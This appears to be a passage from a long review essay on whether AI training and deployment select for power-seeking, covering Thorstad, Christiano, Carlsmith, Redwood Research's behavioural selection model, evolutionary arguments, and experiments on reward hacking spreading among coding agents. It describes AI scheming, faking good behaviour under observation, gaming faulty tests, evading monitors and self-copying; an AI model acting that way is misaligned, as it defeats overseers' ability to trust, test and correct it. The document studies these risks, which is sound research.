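Each step needs its own argument. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Many people want a salary, few would rob a bank for more money, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

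Thorstad argues that the theorems do not show that an agent would try to disempower people. Shutdown avoidance explains only why people might struggle to stop an agent that was already trying to do so. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could use that ability to benefit humanity or save the whales.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an agent by rearranging its values. Someone who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those values the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but does not make the person more likely to commit a crime.

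### The argument from misalignment

The usual informal argument for the strongest claim starts from flaws in AI training. Its first premise is that humanity will soon deploy many misaligned agents, meaning agents with goals that people would not want them to have. Its second premise is that such agents are likely to pursue some of their goals far enough to disempower humanity if they succeed.

Thorstad replies that the premises rely on different kinds of misalignment. An agent that slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea is misaligned, and developers may well deploy agents with flaws that small. But such an agent has no reason to take over the world. The second premise holds only for an agent that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or cares so much about something else that it would accept human disempowerment to get it.

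Defenders of the argument cite faulty rewards and goals that generalise badly. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when it should have used them to open chests. Thorstad accepts that such flaws will occur and that developers may miss some. But he points out that many of the examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument requires.

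The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI system that gives everyone tumours in order to test cancer treatments faster. Thorstad thinks language models understand human values too well to make such crude mistakes. Thorstad told GPT-4o that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give people tumours for this purpose. GPT-4o refused and gave moral reasons.

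A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do during a long task. The coding agents that Luo and colleagues studied sometimes knowingly took shortcuts that undermined their tests, so understanding a task did not ensure that they did it honestly. However, cheating on a programming test is far less serious than disempowering humanity, and neither the chatbot's answer nor the agents' shortcuts settle whether misalignment could become that severe.

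### Replies that start from training

The best reply to the charge that random goals are unrealistic is to ask which goals training is likely to produce. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, expect a model to be more likely to learn a goal the more consistently it goes together with reward. They describe three ways in which this could favour a bad goal:

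- People may make the same mistake across many tasks. If they often reward convincing falsehoods, a model may learn to convince people instead of telling them the truth.
- A model may learn to care about the feedback itself, such as the number that a supervisor records.
- A harmless part of many tasks may become a goal. Many real tasks require resources, so training may repeatedly reinforce acquiring them until the model pursues them for their own sake.

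The last possibility does not depend on instrumental convergence at deployment, since the agent would already value resources for their own sake. It also answers part of Thorstad's objection about rearranged values, because the worry is now that ordinary training pushes many agents in the same direction, rather than that an agent could have had any values at all.

Ngo and colleagues also explain why understanding human wishes may not be enough. A model does not choose its own goals, because the training algorithm strengthens whatever leads to high scores. A model can score well by using its understanding of people either to please them or to exploit their mistakes.

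Thorstad's bank robbery example suggests that an agent's other values will hold it back. Ngo and colleagues agree that a model could learn good goals alongside bad ones, but they doubt that the good goals would keep restraining it. Suppose a model has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If the concept of honesty it learned differs slightly from ours, a capable model that searches through many plans may find a profitable one that fits its concept but not ours. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, with the model's concept of honesty as the measure. People also search for loopholes, but they can consider far fewer plans.

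The usefulness of power also depends on how far a goal extends. A robot whose only goal is to fetch one coffee has little use for power after the coffee arrives. Ngo and colleagues expect more capable models to learn goals that apply over longer periods and in unfamiliar situations. As an early sign, they cite InstructGPT, which learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. The example shows that goals, including desirable ones, can generalise widely.

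Training can also work against power-seeking. If developers penalise an agent for taking resources or permissions it does not need, it may learn to avoid taking them in general. Ngo and colleagues warn that it could instead learn to avoid taking them only where people are watching closely, and to take them discreetly elsewhere, because the extra resources still help it score well. An agent with long-term goals might even behave well in training to keep those goals. Whether either happens depends on what developers can observe and how models generalise, so researchers need experiments to find out.

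Thorstad's strongest claim, that a wide range of agents are likely to seek catastrophic amounts of power, may also be stronger than the argument needs. Carlsmith's premise, as Thorstad presents it, is that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, and a single widely deployed model could be enough for that. Tarsney similarly writes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad would answer that nobody has justified a figure that high, and that the attention governments give to this risk calls for a stronger argument.

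Moderate power-seeking can matter even if no agent aims at catastrophe. An agent that keeps a few unnecessary permissions after each task gradually gains influence, and its owners have less reason to notice than if it tried to take control all at once.

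## How training could select for patterns that seek influence

In Part II of *What failure looks like*, Christiano considers which policies training is likely to leave in place. Developers select policies by their training scores, and a policy that seeks influence may emerge because a high score is a good way to gain influence. In *Sam Clarke's Shortform*, Clarke stresses that this differs from the argument from instrumental convergence, in which one picks a goal at random and asks whether resources would help to achieve it.

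The argument has five premises:

1. Training tries out and refines a huge number of policies, and as models improve, some of these policies will understand the world well enough to plan.
2. A capable policy that seeks influence will score well, because developers strengthen and deploy whatever scores well.
3. Such policies are common, or training can easily reach them.
4. Once such a policy has appeared, further training does not remove it.
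5. Tests for good behaviour do not remove it either, because behaving well in tests is also a way to gain influence.

Christiano does not know how often training would find such policies. He thinks it very plausible that training would find them by default and possible, though less likely, that it would do so almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it. The argument applies equally to a developer with no competitors.

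### Would an influence-seeker score well?

A model can pursue a high score as a strategy only if it knows that it is in training and what the training rewards. Researchers call this knowledge situational awareness. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) expects advanced systems that do real tasks with internet access to have it by default, because it helps with those tasks and the information is easy to find.

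Carlsmith is less sure that a high score would serve the model's goals. The schemers in *Scheming AIs* seek high scores in order to gain power later, for a goal that extends beyond the current episode. An episode is the period over which training pushes a model to do well. Training keeps adjusting a schemer even while it scores well, so its goal may not survive. Carlsmith compares this to someone who stacks bricks in the desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine constantly adjusts their brain to make them stack better. By the end, they might be obsessed with bricks, or at least prefer different charities.

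The goal could also drift, because once a model pursues a high score only as a means, many other long-term goals would lead to the same behaviour, and the reward would not favour the original one. Even if the goal survives, a model that holds it must still gain power. If only a model two generations later will be strong enough to take power, today's schemer has to shape the goals of both successors, which might lower its own score.

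These doubts apply more to schemers than to influence-seeking in general. A pattern that aims only to keep shaping the model's behaviour in deployment does not have to wait for later generations. Patterns can also gain influence without any plan, as EURISKO's rule did when it took credit for other rules. But such a pattern succeeds only where its particular trick works, whereas Christiano is worried about policies that can adapt.

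### Are such policies common?

Christiano expects many influence-seekers because a wide variety of goals could lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. Carlsmith calls this a counting argument. The strict form is that more schemers than non-schemers would score highly, so training will probably select a schemer. The hazy form is only that a model could become a schemer in many ways and still score well, so the possibility deserves real weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Carlsmith relies on the hazy form and admits that it is not especially principled.

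The strict form has an obvious gap, because training may favour one type of motive however many goals belong to the other types. Similarly, if Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that tells us little about where he ate last night unless we know which food he prefers.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects this reasoning because similar counts give wrong predictions elsewhere in machine learning. Of the functions that fit a network's training data, far more fail on new data than succeed, so a simple count would predict that trained networks are useless on new data, yet they often generalise well. Defenders reply that they never meant to count functions, and that the possibilities should be weighted by how readily training finds them. This is reasonable, but nobody has measured these weights for goals. Until someone does, the count provides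 little evidence, much as Thorstad argues about the theorems on power.

Strong selection can also overcome a large numerical advantage for schemer-like goals. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ of them for every non-schemer-like goal that scores well. A hundred training updates that each eliminated half of the remaining schemer-like goals would cancel this advantage, and a hundred updates take little compute. However, the updates can do this only if schemers score worse, and Christiano's argument assumes that they score just as well.

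### Does gradual change keep them out?

One reason for reassurance, according to Christiano, is that training gradually modifies policies that already work, rather than picking finished policies out of a vast collection. A model may therefore be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score.

He replies that models will eventually become that sophisticated. If a model still represents the intended goal imperfectly at that point, a small increase in influence-seeking would improve its score as much as a small improvement in that representation. Training would then not favour improving the representation over increasing influence-seeking.

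Carlsmith also doubts that training could gradually turn an honest model into a schemer. Each of many tiny changes would have to raise the score, and a half-formed schemer might score no better than before. Carlsmith takes this objection seriously but doesn't consider it decisive, because people wrongly raised the same objection to the evolution of eyes. A long-term goal might also arise by chance before the model understands its situation. At that stage, training penalises the goal whenever it lowers the model's reward, and developers can design tasks in which it does.

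Much therefore depends on whether a model acquires good motives before it can reason about its own training. Flawed rewards make good motives harder to acquire, because even a model that fully understands and shares its developers' aims will lose points wherever the reward departs from those aims, and a better understanding of the goal can't recover them.

### The behavioural selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, presents a way to compare motives by how strongly training selects for them. The basic idea is that we should expect an AI to have cognitive patterns that make it behave in ways that get those patterns selected.

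A cognitive pattern is a computation inside a model that affects its actions, perhaps only in some situations. Its influence is how much those actions would change without it. One way to measure this is to disable the pattern, for example by setting some of the network's weights to zero, and compare the probabilities of the model's actions before and after. The change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

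Suppose a machine grabs trash 90% of the time it sees some. Disabling one pattern lowers this to 20%, a divergence of about 1.36, while disabling another lowers it only to 85%, a divergence of about 0.012. By this measure, the first pattern has more than 100 times as much influence in that situation.

To predict which patterns will gain influence, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph of the consequences of a model's actions. One possible consequence is that the pattern behind an action has influence in deployment, meaning whenever the model does useful work, inside or outside the company. They work out how strongly training selects a pattern by identifying the actions it would produce, then following the graph's arrows to see how much those actions add to its influence.

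In one example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a reward model's rating. Training strengthens the patterns that earned reward, which gives them influence in deployment. That influence then leads to longer-term results, such as power or money.

Suppose there are ten tests worth one point each, but two of them wrongly fail correct code. Suppose also that the reward model can add as many as five points and gives slightly higher scores to code that comes with a confident summary.

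| What the pattern aims at | Tests passed | Rating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code and an honest summary | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Passing every test | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| The highest possible reward | 10 | 5 | 15 |

In a simplified model, each round of training multiplies a pattern's influence by its reward, and only the ratios between patterns matter. If the honest pattern and the reward-maximising pattern start with equal influence, after ten rounds the reward-maximising pattern has (15/12)¹⁰, or about 9.3, times as much influence as the honest one. The developers wanted correct code and an honest summary, but two bad tests and a slightly biased rating were enough to favour the reward-maximising pattern.

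Training can also select for a motive that doesn't aim at anything that causes selection. Suppose a pattern aims to get a high number into the file where developers record rewards. If it does this by passing tests, it also earns the real reward, and training strengthens it. If it only changes the file, it gains nothing, because training still uses the real reward. Whether training strengthens the pattern therefore depends on the model's abilities as well as its motives.

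### Three types of motive that can earn the highest reward

Mallen and Shlegeris describe three types of motive that could lead a model to score the maximum 15 points in this example. Models with different motives would be hard to tell apart in training but could behave very differently afterwards.

| Type | Final aim | In training | In deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Influence in deployment, or something close to its cause, such as reward | Does what scores best | Probably keeps doing what brings reward or selection |
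| Schemer | A long-term goal that influence would help with | Does what scores best, unless another route to the goal looks better | Probably seeks long-term power, because it helps with almost any long-term goal |
| Mixture of narrow drives | Many smaller things, such as passing tests and pleasing the rater | Scores well wherever a suitable drive exists | Depends on the drives, and may differ little from training |

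A mixture of narrow drives works less well on unfamiliar tasks. For example, a coding agent that starts training on legal documents might have no drive that fits them. If some part of the model identifies what would score well and steers the model towards it, training strengthens that general tendency. Similarly, language models learn general rules about text because these help in more places than memorised passages do. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, a few narrow drives may be enough, and the general tendency would have little advantage.

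Fitness-seekers are generally less dangerous than schemers. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, copies of a schemer may all work towards the same distant goal, whereas a reward-seeking copy cares only about its own reward. It would report another copy's misconduct if reporting earned a reward. Developers could also satisfy many fitness-seekers without giving up much. Fitness-seekers could still contribute to a loss of human control.

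### When reward and selection conflict

A reward-seeker and a deployment influence-seeker are both fitness-seekers, and they act alike as long as reward alone determines whether a model is deployed. They act differently once developers test a model before deciding whether to deploy it.

Suppose developers make the coding agent a genuine offer of 100 points to break a program on purpose, when honest work would earn at most 15. A reward-seeker accepts and earns at least 85 points more than it would from honest work, even though the developers will then retrain or discard it. An influence-seeker declines, which makes it more likely to still be running next month.

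Redwood Research calls such experiments "honest tests" and points out that they work only if the model believes the offer. A model might reasonably suspect that the developers will stop it before it collects the reward, and refuse for that reason. Since a model with the intended motives would also refuse, accepting is good evidence of a problem, but refusing is only weak evidence that there is none.

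Reward and selection can also conflict within training itself. Some algorithms limit how much one update can change the probability of an action, usually to around 20%. Suppose three points above average is enough to reach this limit, and a model can choose between three extra points for certain and a one-in-five chance of 20. The gamble is worth four points on average, so a reward-seeker takes it. But the certain option brings the largest possible update every time, while the gamble does so only one time in five. A pattern that maximises its own influence would choose the certain option and gain influence faster. A reward-seeker that placed little extra value on very high rewards would do equally well here, so the limit does not specifically favour influence-seekers.

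Training might also turn a schemer into an influence-seeker. If the schemer never has to act on its long-term goal, it may lose the reasoning that connects the goal to deployment and keep only the desire to be deployed. Redwood Research notes that an influence-seeker could similarly become a reward-seeker. If high reward always leads to deployment, the influence-seeker may lose any tendency to pursue deployment by other means. Tests that separate reward from deployment make this less likely, because they penalise caring only about reward.

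Influence-seekers differ from schemers mainly in how far ahead they look. An influence-seeker typically cares about the next selection step or the coming deployment, while a schemer may care about what happens decades later. This difference might not last, because an influence-seeker that has secured its role has little left to gain in the short term. Even a slight concern for its later influence could then start to determine what it does.

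### Why the highest-scoring motive may not win

Mallen and Shlegeris use the term "implicit priors" for all factors other than reward that make some motives more likely than others. They compare their model to Bayesian inference, in which the hypothesis that best fits the evidence can still be improbable if it was very improbable to begin with.

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict human text before it trains on rewards, is the largest of these influences on current models. Suppose it gives the honest pattern in the coding example 1,000 times as much influence as the reward-maximising one. After ten rounds, the honest pattern still has more than 100 times as much, and the reward-maximising pattern overtakes it only in round 31. If developers stop training before then, the honest pattern will still have more influence, despite its lower score.

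Real training can fail to reinforce a behaviour no matter how many rounds it runs, because a model cannot be rewarded for something it never tries. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, many models probably finish training without discovering some of the reward hacks that would have increased their reward. But pretraining is likely to matter less as developers intensify reward-based training.

Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers, since a single goal that covers every situation could take up less of the network than a long list of drives. Schemers gain further if training favours simple goals, because they can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one. But schemers are at a disadvantage on speed, because they have to work out that a high score serves their goal. A reward-seeker can skip that step, and a narrow drive needs hardly any reasoning.

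Carlsmith roughly compares these two effects. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts. Each concept, such as honesty, then takes up a millionth of the model, so a schemer saves at most about that much by having a simpler goal. If the model can take 10,000 steps of computation in sequence and the schemer's extra reasoning uses ten of them, the schemer loses a thousandth of those steps. On these numbers, the fraction of computation lost is 1,000 times the fraction of parameters saved.

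That comparison assumes that a share of the parameters and a share of the thinking time are about equally valuable, which nobody has shown. It also describes a model that must finish thinking within a fixed number of steps. Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and ten extra steps would lengthen those chains very little. Carlsmith expected the calculation to apply less well to models that can reason for longer or remember earlier conclusions.

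The intended motives may have an advantage too. Developers describe them to the model at length, and human writing contains many examples of honesty and helpfulness. Flawed rewards could also distort a well-meaning model's beliefs without changing its motives. A model that loses points for refusing to hard-code an answer may conclude that its developers want hard-coded answers. Unlike a reward-seeker, it might stop writing them once its developers convinced it that they didn't want them.

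In 2023, Carlsmith estimated about a 25% chance that a model would scheme if it were somewhat better than humans, pursued goals coherently, understood its situation and had ordinary training on varied long tasks. Carlsmith described this as a gut estimate.

### What the behavioural selection model leaves out

The model works best if training's effect on a pattern doesn't depend much on what happened earlier in training. In practice, early accidents can have lasting effects. For example, an AI that happens to get caught the first few times it tries a reward hack may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. The model would also be of little use if future AI systems designed their successors' motives directly instead of selecting motives by the behaviour they produce.

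In May 2026, Mallen acknowledged that the model has a more important omission because it ignores reflection. An AI that reflects thinks about its own motives and changes them, and Mallen wrote that this might even be the main cause of AI motivations. Mallen also wished the original account had emphasised cultural change more. Much of what people want comes from their culture rather than from what helped their ancestors reproduce. AI systems that share memories and messages could likewise pass on motives that training never selected.

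These omissions do not clearly make influence-seeking more or less likely. An AI that reflects on a crude desire for reward might decide to be helpful instead, or it might develop a more ambitious goal. Redwood Research suspects that such AIs would tend to end up with long-term goals, since a model that cares only about its current reward has little reason to preserve that desire for the future. But this is also speculation about systems that reflect far more than any studied so far.

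### Selecting against the visible cases

Developers can reject models that behave badly in tests, but this also affects which kinds of misaligned model remain. Suppose a developer trains 100 models, of which 60 are reward-seekers, 10 are influence-seekers and 30 have the intended motives. A test rejects 90% of the reward-seekers, 10% of the influence-seekers and none of the others. This leaves 6 reward-seekers, 9 influence-seekers and 30 models with the intended motives. The share of misaligned models falls from 70% to 33%, but the share of influence-seekers rises from 10% to 20%, and running the same test again would remove few of them.

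The result is much worse if training rarely produces the intended motives. Of 89 reward-seekers, 10 influence-seekers and one model with the intended motives, about 9, 9 and 1 respectively would pass the same test, so a model that passes is still almost certainly misaligned. How reassuring a pass is depends on what training usually produces, which the test alone can't show.

Training a model until it passes a test is riskier than using the test to choose between models. The developer changes a model that failed, and the change may correct its motives or only the behaviour that the test measures. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes how, each time developers punish the misconduct they notice, they may be left with the same motive in a form that is harder to notice. Eventually they could see no misconduct and conclude that they have solved the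 problem while the motive remains.

Developers can avoid the ratchet by keeping some good measures out of training and refusing to deploy a model that does badly on them. Redwood Research thinks this would not be exceptionally difficult for a developer that was not in a race. However, this would detect misaligned models without fixing them, so a developer whose training kept producing them would have nothing to deploy. Competition makes it more tempting to train a model until the warning signs disappear, but a developer with no rivals would feel some of the same temptation if it had spent a lot of money on training.

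Christiano claims more generally that attempts to suppress influence-seeking, which he calls "immune systems", work only while the suppressor knows or understands something that the influence-seeker does not. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, other AI systems will have to do the suppressing. Developers would probably produce these by machine learning too, so the suppressors could become influence-seekers themselves.

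A suppressor does not have to be more intelligent than what it suppresses. Bank auditors can catch a cleverer fraudster because they have access to the accounts. Developers also have access that could help them, since they decide what a model sees and can examine its internal computations. Mallen and Shlegeris think that being able to examine these computations could be a lasting advantage, because a pattern may have no deliberate control over how its computations look at a low level. But the available methods for doing this may not be reliable enough, and training a model against them can make their readings meaningless even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Christiano's condition is therefore plausible, but people may still be able to meet it once models can outthink them.

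### Better rewards

Developers can also reduce the advantage that flawed rewards give to unintended motives. In the coding example, correcting the two bad tests raises the honest pattern's reward from 12 to 14. After ten rounds from an equal start, the reward-maximising pattern would have about twice the honest pattern's influence, instead of 9.3 times. If the honest pattern started with 1,000 times as much influence, it would stay ahead for about 100 rounds instead of 30.

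But even a perfect reward would only make the intended motives as successful as the others. A schemer could also write correct code and an honest summary, and would receive the same 15 points. Rewarding a model's individual steps instead of their outcomes, as MONA does, has the same limit. Redwood Research expects it to favour models that care about the return on a single action over those that care about a whole episode, which may be safer. But according to Mallen and Shlegeris, this kind of supervision doesn't make schemers less successful, since they will pursue whatever leads to deployment.

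Better rewards can still improve the work of a model whose motives are wrong. A reward-seeker only has to learn what now earns reward, so a little training might be enough to redirect it. Redwood Research recommends careful scoring towards the end of training, particularly for safety research, where people may not notice poor work. Developers can also try to stop reward hacking from shaping a model's wider motives. One method, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that exploiting the reward is allowed.

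### Satisfying cheap preferences

If a model has an unintended desire that takes few resources to satisfy, developers could satisfy it. Redwood Research compares such desires to hunger. Evolution made people care about food, and a hungry person can be decent, but almost anyone would steal if they had no other way to eat. Societies therefore try to ensure people can get food honestly.

Suppose a model wants training to reinforce its actions but doesn't care whether anyone uses the resulting version. Developers could calculate the update with a high reward and then leave it out of the deployed model. Redwood Research proposes that developers first look for a benefit that is easy to provide and that the model values as much as, say, a 99% chance of getting the easily provided benefit it wants most. They would then provide the benefit they found for every task unless they caught the model undermining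 them, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

The model would then have little to gain from rebelling. If all its unintended desires are cheap to satisfy, it should rebel only if

probability of success > 0.99 × probability that the developers keep paying

where both probabilities are the model's own estimates. If it is 90% sure that the developers will keep paying, it needs about an 89% chance of success before rebellion is worthwhile. If it is only 50% sure, a chance just under 50% is enough. Developers therefore have to be honest with their models, including in experiments. A very powerful model could be confident of success, so Redwood Research does not regard the method as a permanent solution.

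It may also be hard to find out what a model wants. Mallen offered Claude Opus 4.6 either a $50 donation to charity or a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model generally denied having preferences of its own, though in one of two attempts it reluctantly chose the donation. Its denials are weak evidence that it had none, because a model might deny having preferences if it expected its developers to disapprove of them.

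Satisfying a model's desire for reward could make its work better or worse. A model that no longer needs to chase reward might concentrate on helping, especially with work that nobody can check closely. It might also give up sooner when a task is difficult. The greatest danger is that meeting the easily satisfied desires would leave a worse one to drive the model's behaviour. If 90% of a model's unintended motivation is a desire for reward and 10% is a desire for power, giving it the reward leaves power as the main thing it still wants. It would still have some reason to behave well, since it could lose the reward if it were caught misbehaving.

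A related proposal would make payments attractive even to models with larger ambitions. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to value each additional resource less than the one before. For example, a system that valued money by its square root would prefer a certain $40, which it would value at about 6.3, to an even chance of $100 or nothing, which it would value at 5, although the gamble pays $50 on average. A misaligned system with this attitude might prefer a modest payment to a small chance of a successful rebellion. But training would have to instil the attitude reliably in a system where it had failed to instil other intended motives.

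Payments are least suited to deployment influence-seekers. These systems seek to do the work themselves, so a reward that affects no deployed model has no value to them. Some might accept a minor role, such as reviewing code alongside other systems. One that sought to do a company's most important work would be seeking influence that its developers had reason to withhold.

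## Selection among AI systems after deployment

Selection continues after developers release a model. People keep and copy some models, prompts and ways of working more than others, and these become more common even if nobody planned it.

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Members of a population must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (inheritance), and some variants must leave more offspring than others (unequal propagation). None of this requires genes or living things, so software can meet them. At least four things that AI systems use or produce could meet these conditions.

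| What people or systems copy | How it varies | Why some variants spread more |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Developers and users retrain them | Customers and developers keep the ones they like |
| Prompts | People or other models rewrite them | Companies reuse the ones that work |
| Memory files and shared records | Agents add to them as they work | Later agents reuse some entries and ignore others |
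| Outputs used as training data | Different models write different things | Developers keep text that scored well |

Inheritance is strongest for models, because a computer can copy their weights exactly. It is probably weakest for training data, because the next model learns from one system's text mixed with a lot of other text.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions and that the most influential ones will be selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans, so an AI can be selfish without having a selfish motive. For example, an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems counts as selfish if those systems happen to be harder to understand, because people then have less control over them.

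Hendrycks imagines companies giving their agents goals along with constraints. One company tells its agent not to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will generally earn more. Other companies copy the second company or lose business. After months without a visible mistake, managers stop checking the agents' work and let them control bank accounts or hire and fire staff. Eventually AI systems develop their own successors, perhaps within minutes, and the original designers' intentions stop mattering.

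Animals often help their relatives, or others that may return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that kinship or reciprocity would lead AI systems to help people once the systems surpass people at everything.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that agents with looser constraints earn more. Whether they do depends on how often companies get caught and how much they lose when they do, which governments and customers can change. The argument also relies heavily on rivalry, which Hendrycks calls the driving force behind the transfer of decisions to AI.

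### Bred or feral

Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's three conditions do not predict selfishness. Dogs meet them, but many breeds are meek and obedient because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Blind selection tends to produce selfishness, but people still decide which AI systems to develop, release and discard, and they mostly want helpful ones. Boudry and Friederich therefore regard today's AI as domesticated. They think domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and could breed AI for war.

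A model that was already selfish might hide this from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich answer that this objection assumes the selfishness that natural selection was supposed to explain. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it is little reassurance if ordinary training can produce a selfish model. Boudry and Friederich also accept that AI systems that "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision, could be a grave danger.

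In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where they do not. But they were much less confident that breeding would keep AI under control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarises their reasons in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Farmers bred animals for traits that didn't make them harder to control, while developers breed AI for intelligence, which could help it deceive people and escape. Imperfect control also selects for AI that evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

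Boudry responded in an essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and in a shorter commentary in the journal that had published their paper. He pointed out that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because skill at chess doesn't include understanding people or the computer the program runs on, and newer models need both kinds of understanding for their work.

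Müller and colleagues had also objected that AI has many breeders. Even if a company selects for docility, the platforms that use its models may select for engagement. Boudry replied that medieval crops had thousands of breeders too, and that varied tastes make it less likely that all AI will evolve in one direction. He wrote that AI bred for engagement might do harm, but that the harm would come from the intentions of the people who profit from it, as it does with cigarettes.

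This reply explains who is responsible for the harm, but selection would still favour a chatbot for its influence over its users. Boudry's argument works better against the idea that such a chatbot would acquire an animal's drive to survive and dominate. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, likewise argues that language models lack this drive. But Heylighen traces the drive in organisms to natural selection, so the argument is less reassuring about AI systems that have competed to survive for many generations.

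In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which models copied themselves without being explicitly asked to, or broke into other computers to make the copies. They acknowledged that evolution had not produced this ability, but said it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

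Boudry expects some AI to go feral eventually. He compares it to computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with security software for decades without causing a catastrophe. Both sides therefore agree that blind evolution would be dangerous, but disagree mainly about how close it is and whether people could contain it. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for a measurable way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

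### A simulated market

Most of this debate is theoretical, but *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment. In each run, 20 agents answered difficult arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. All used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid nothing for wrong answers but one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. The two markets were about equally harsh at first. An agent that is right 37% of the time loses an average of 215 units per round in the first market, and an agent that writes 310 tokens per round loses 210 in the second.

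When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt Sonnet wrote by rewriting that of one of the five most profitable agents. In a neutral condition without money, the researchers replaced two random agents each round with rewritten copies of other random agents. The table gives averages over ten runs per condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Original prompts with surviving descendants |
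|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

Rewriting may tend to make prompts more elaborate and answers more accurate even without selection, although the rise in the neutral condition was not statistically significant. Some of the rise to 94% may therefore be due to rewriting, but final accuracy was significantly higher than in the neutral condition. The fall to 10% is clearer evidence of selection because it was in the opposite direction to any such effect.

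Accuracy fell in the second market because Sonnet needs to write out its working to get such sums right, and the cheapest prompts, one of which began "You are a silent calculator", stopped it from doing so. Nobody in that market paid for wrong answers, and the agents could not have planned this, since they didn't know the rules and had no feedback or memory.

Pilgrim and colleagues write that the result resembles the selfish behaviour that Hendrycks describes, but the resemblance is slight. The experiment shows that selection can change a trait that nobody rewards if it is linked to one that is rewarded. It does not show influence-seeking, because the successful agents gained no control over anyone. If a chatbot's influence over its users were similarly linked to low cost or high ratings, selection could increase that influence too, but the experiment did not test this.

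Real customers would also stop paying for arithmetic that is wrong nine times in ten. The result is more relevant to work that customers can't or don't check.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up behaviour from one another while they work, without anyone replacing the unsuccessful ones. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. They were told not to cheat the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

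Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, where code that passed the tests was labelled "accepted". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example of cheating to follow, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when they were given this sentence. With an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 did.

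Agents still copied cheats that had been rejected. Adding to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced the share of agents who cheated from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission and learn from the code how to pass the test. They can still learn this from rejected cheats that stay visible in the record.

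Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, without any labels. One agent in each network cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the round after its first cheat to 30% three rounds later, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. In a separate team experiment, warnings worked much less well when the record labelled the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 82% of agents cheated with that label and 20% without it.

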